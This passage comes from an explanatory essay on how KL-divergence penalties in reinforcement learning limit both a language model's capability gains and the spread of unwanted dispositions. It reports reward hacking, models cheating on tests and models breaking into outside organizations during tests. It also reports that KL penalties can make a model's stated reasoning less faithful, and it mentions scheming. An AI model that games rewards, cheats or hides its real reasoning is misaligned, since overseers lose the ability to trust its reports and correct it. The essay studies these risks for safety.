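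Cutting the budget by 72% therefore loses one point on the easy problems and 41 on the hard ones. A limit that has little effect on problems the base model often solves can remove most of the progress on those it almost never solves. A tight limit should most reduce new abilities, such as writing programs in the invented factory language, where success required at least 8.5 nats per answer.

Something similar happens within an answer. In the example with one changed token in 50, the average is 0.006 nats per token. A ceiling of 0.05 nats on every token is eight times that average, but it would limit the decisive token's probability to 7.8% instead of 20%. A ceiling on the answer's total avoids this problem because the model can use the whole allowance on the few tokens that matter.

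### How a limit can block the route

Even a limit that permits the final model can prevent training from reaching it. Suppose a task takes three decisions, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. With β at 0.05, the best policy gets all three right almost every time. That policy is 6.9 nats from the base model, so it earns a reward of nearly 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.35.

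But training starts from the base. A better first decision pays off only when the other two are also right, which at the start happens 1% of the time. If $q$ is the current chance of getting each decision right, the penalty cancels the reward's push when

$$\ln\frac{\text{current odds}}{\text{base odds}}=\frac{q^2}{\beta}$$

With β at 0.05, the two sides balance when $q$ reaches about 14%. Training stops there, with a success rate of 0.3%, far from a policy that scores much higher on the same objective. With β at 0.04, the two sides never balance at a low success rate, and the model's success rate climbs to nearly 100%. A weight of 0.05 is within the range people use. Chen, Razin and colleagues used it in their study of forgetting, and Lambert gives it as a setting in one open training library. GRPO divides advantages by their spread, which magnifies rare successes, so real runs should be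 less likely to get stuck at this exact weight.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, observed something like this in a very small model. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 85 million weights to add numbers of up to seven digits and write out each step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight digits. Nearly all of the working is the same for eight digits as for seven. The pretrained model went wrong at the few points where it had to handle the extra digit, because it tended to process the number as if it were shorter, and a mistake there always ruined the answer. It was also much less certain at these points than elsewhere.

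Under a standard KL penalty, the probability of the right token at these points often fell back to where it had started. Vassoyan and colleagues then scaled the penalty at each token by a power of the pretrained model's certainty,

$$\hat J=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The penalty then barely applies where the pretrained model is unsure. This model learned significantly better, and it kept a high probability on the right tokens. The method doesn't help where a pretrained model is confidently wrong, and a toy addition task says little about the size of the effect in large models. It does show that a penalty can undo progress at the points that decide the answer.

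*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that PPO usually subtracts the KL at each token from the reward. Longer answers add up more KL, so this may also discourage the model from writing them. In the terminal-agent runs, the model's reasoning and commands grew longer as its scores rose over the first 150 steps, so suppressing length could suppress some of the gain. Ivison and colleagues allowed up to 65,536 tokens per task. At 0.006 nats per token, an answer that long would be about 390 nats from the base. A budget of 30 nats would allow less than a tenth as much KL per token.

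The minimum-KL bound doesn't require budgets to grow with length, but training overshoots the minimum, and the excess adds up over a long answer.

### Training on easier tasks

A developer could also limit optimization without measuring KL. *We need to RL less*, a post from August 2026, argues that developers train models too hard on tasks at the edge of the models' ability. It blames this for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in ways its developers did not intend, and for recent incidents in which models broke into outside organizations during tests. On this account, a model that can barely solve its tasks has no capacity left for anything except what the grader rewards. The post proposes tasks that the model solves in about four tries on average. Current practice favours tasks that the model usually fails on a single try but solves within 64. The post also suggests training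 the largest model only lightly, for conversation and research ideas, and using smaller, heavily trained models for programming.

The replies are mostly about capability. One commenter describes a model that answered an obscure question about a video game by downloading and reading 84 megabytes of decompiled source code, and concludes, "Good luck getting people to give up capabilities." Another asks what would make up for the loss. A third illustrates a conjecture with invented numbers. Suppose each hard task adds ten times as much capability as an easy one but 100 times as much misalignment. A laboratory could then replace each hard task with ten easy ones and get the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. The commenter says nobody knows whether the real numbers look like this. The post's author replies that a model that cheats less might be useful enough to offset some lost capability,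 but doesn't know whether it would be.

A tight limit may reduce capability less than the replies assume. A model that needs four tries succeeds about 25% of the time, which is within the 20% to 80% range that Lambert says many developers already use. At that rate, 90% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones, so the model can learn from nearly every group. At a 1.5% success rate, the commenter's figure for hard tasks, only 11% of groups contain both.

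Easier tasks also require less movement. Raising the success rate from 25% to 90% takes at least 0.95 nats, while raising it from 1.5% to 90% takes at least 3.5. But a model soon masters tasks that it starts out solving a quarter of the time. If the developer keeps replacing them with slightly harder ones, a long run could end up as far from the base as one that started with hard tasks.

### How much protection a short distance gives

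One reply connects the post to a point by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He warns that if small amounts of reinforcement learning already cause misbehaviour, it is little comfort that reinforcement learning moves models only a short way.

The arithmetic of KL budgets supports him. Suppose a base model shows an unwanted disposition in one answer out of 1,000. A budget of 1 nat per answer is tight enough to prevent many gains in ability, but it would still allow the disposition to reach 22%. Guaranteeing that it stays below 1% would require a budget of about 0.014 nats, which could raise a 50% success rate to only 58%. The figures for the disposition are worst cases, in which training uses the whole budget to increase it. Most training would use the budget to solve problems, but a reward that favours cheating would direct it toward cheating.

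A KL limit may also restrain wording more than plans. If the base model would cheat on a test in one answer out of 100, always cheating takes only 4.6 nats of KL divergence, however long the answer is. A new writing style that adds 0.01 nats to each of 10,000 tokens takes 100 nats. Under a tight limit, a model could therefore keep the base model's ordinary prose and still produce reasoning that leads to cheating. The limit can also affect oversight. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, reported in June 2026 that KL penalties in reinforcement learning can make a model's stated reasoning less faithful to what it does.

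Developers could apply the limit only where behaviour matters and leave the training tasks free. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tried this with supervised fine-tuning in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. They penalized KL divergence from the original model only on about 300 examples of good behaviour. This was one of the two methods, out of seven compared, that best preserved general behaviour for a given level of task performance, though all seven showed a trade-off between the two.

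The protection also worked only for problems close to the examples used. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on greatest-common-divisor problems in a way that taught it to agree with users. Only examples of disagreement about greatest common divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers to these problems. A developer who limits drift this way would need examples close to the situations where the model might misbehave, and for scheming, those situations are hard to list in advance.
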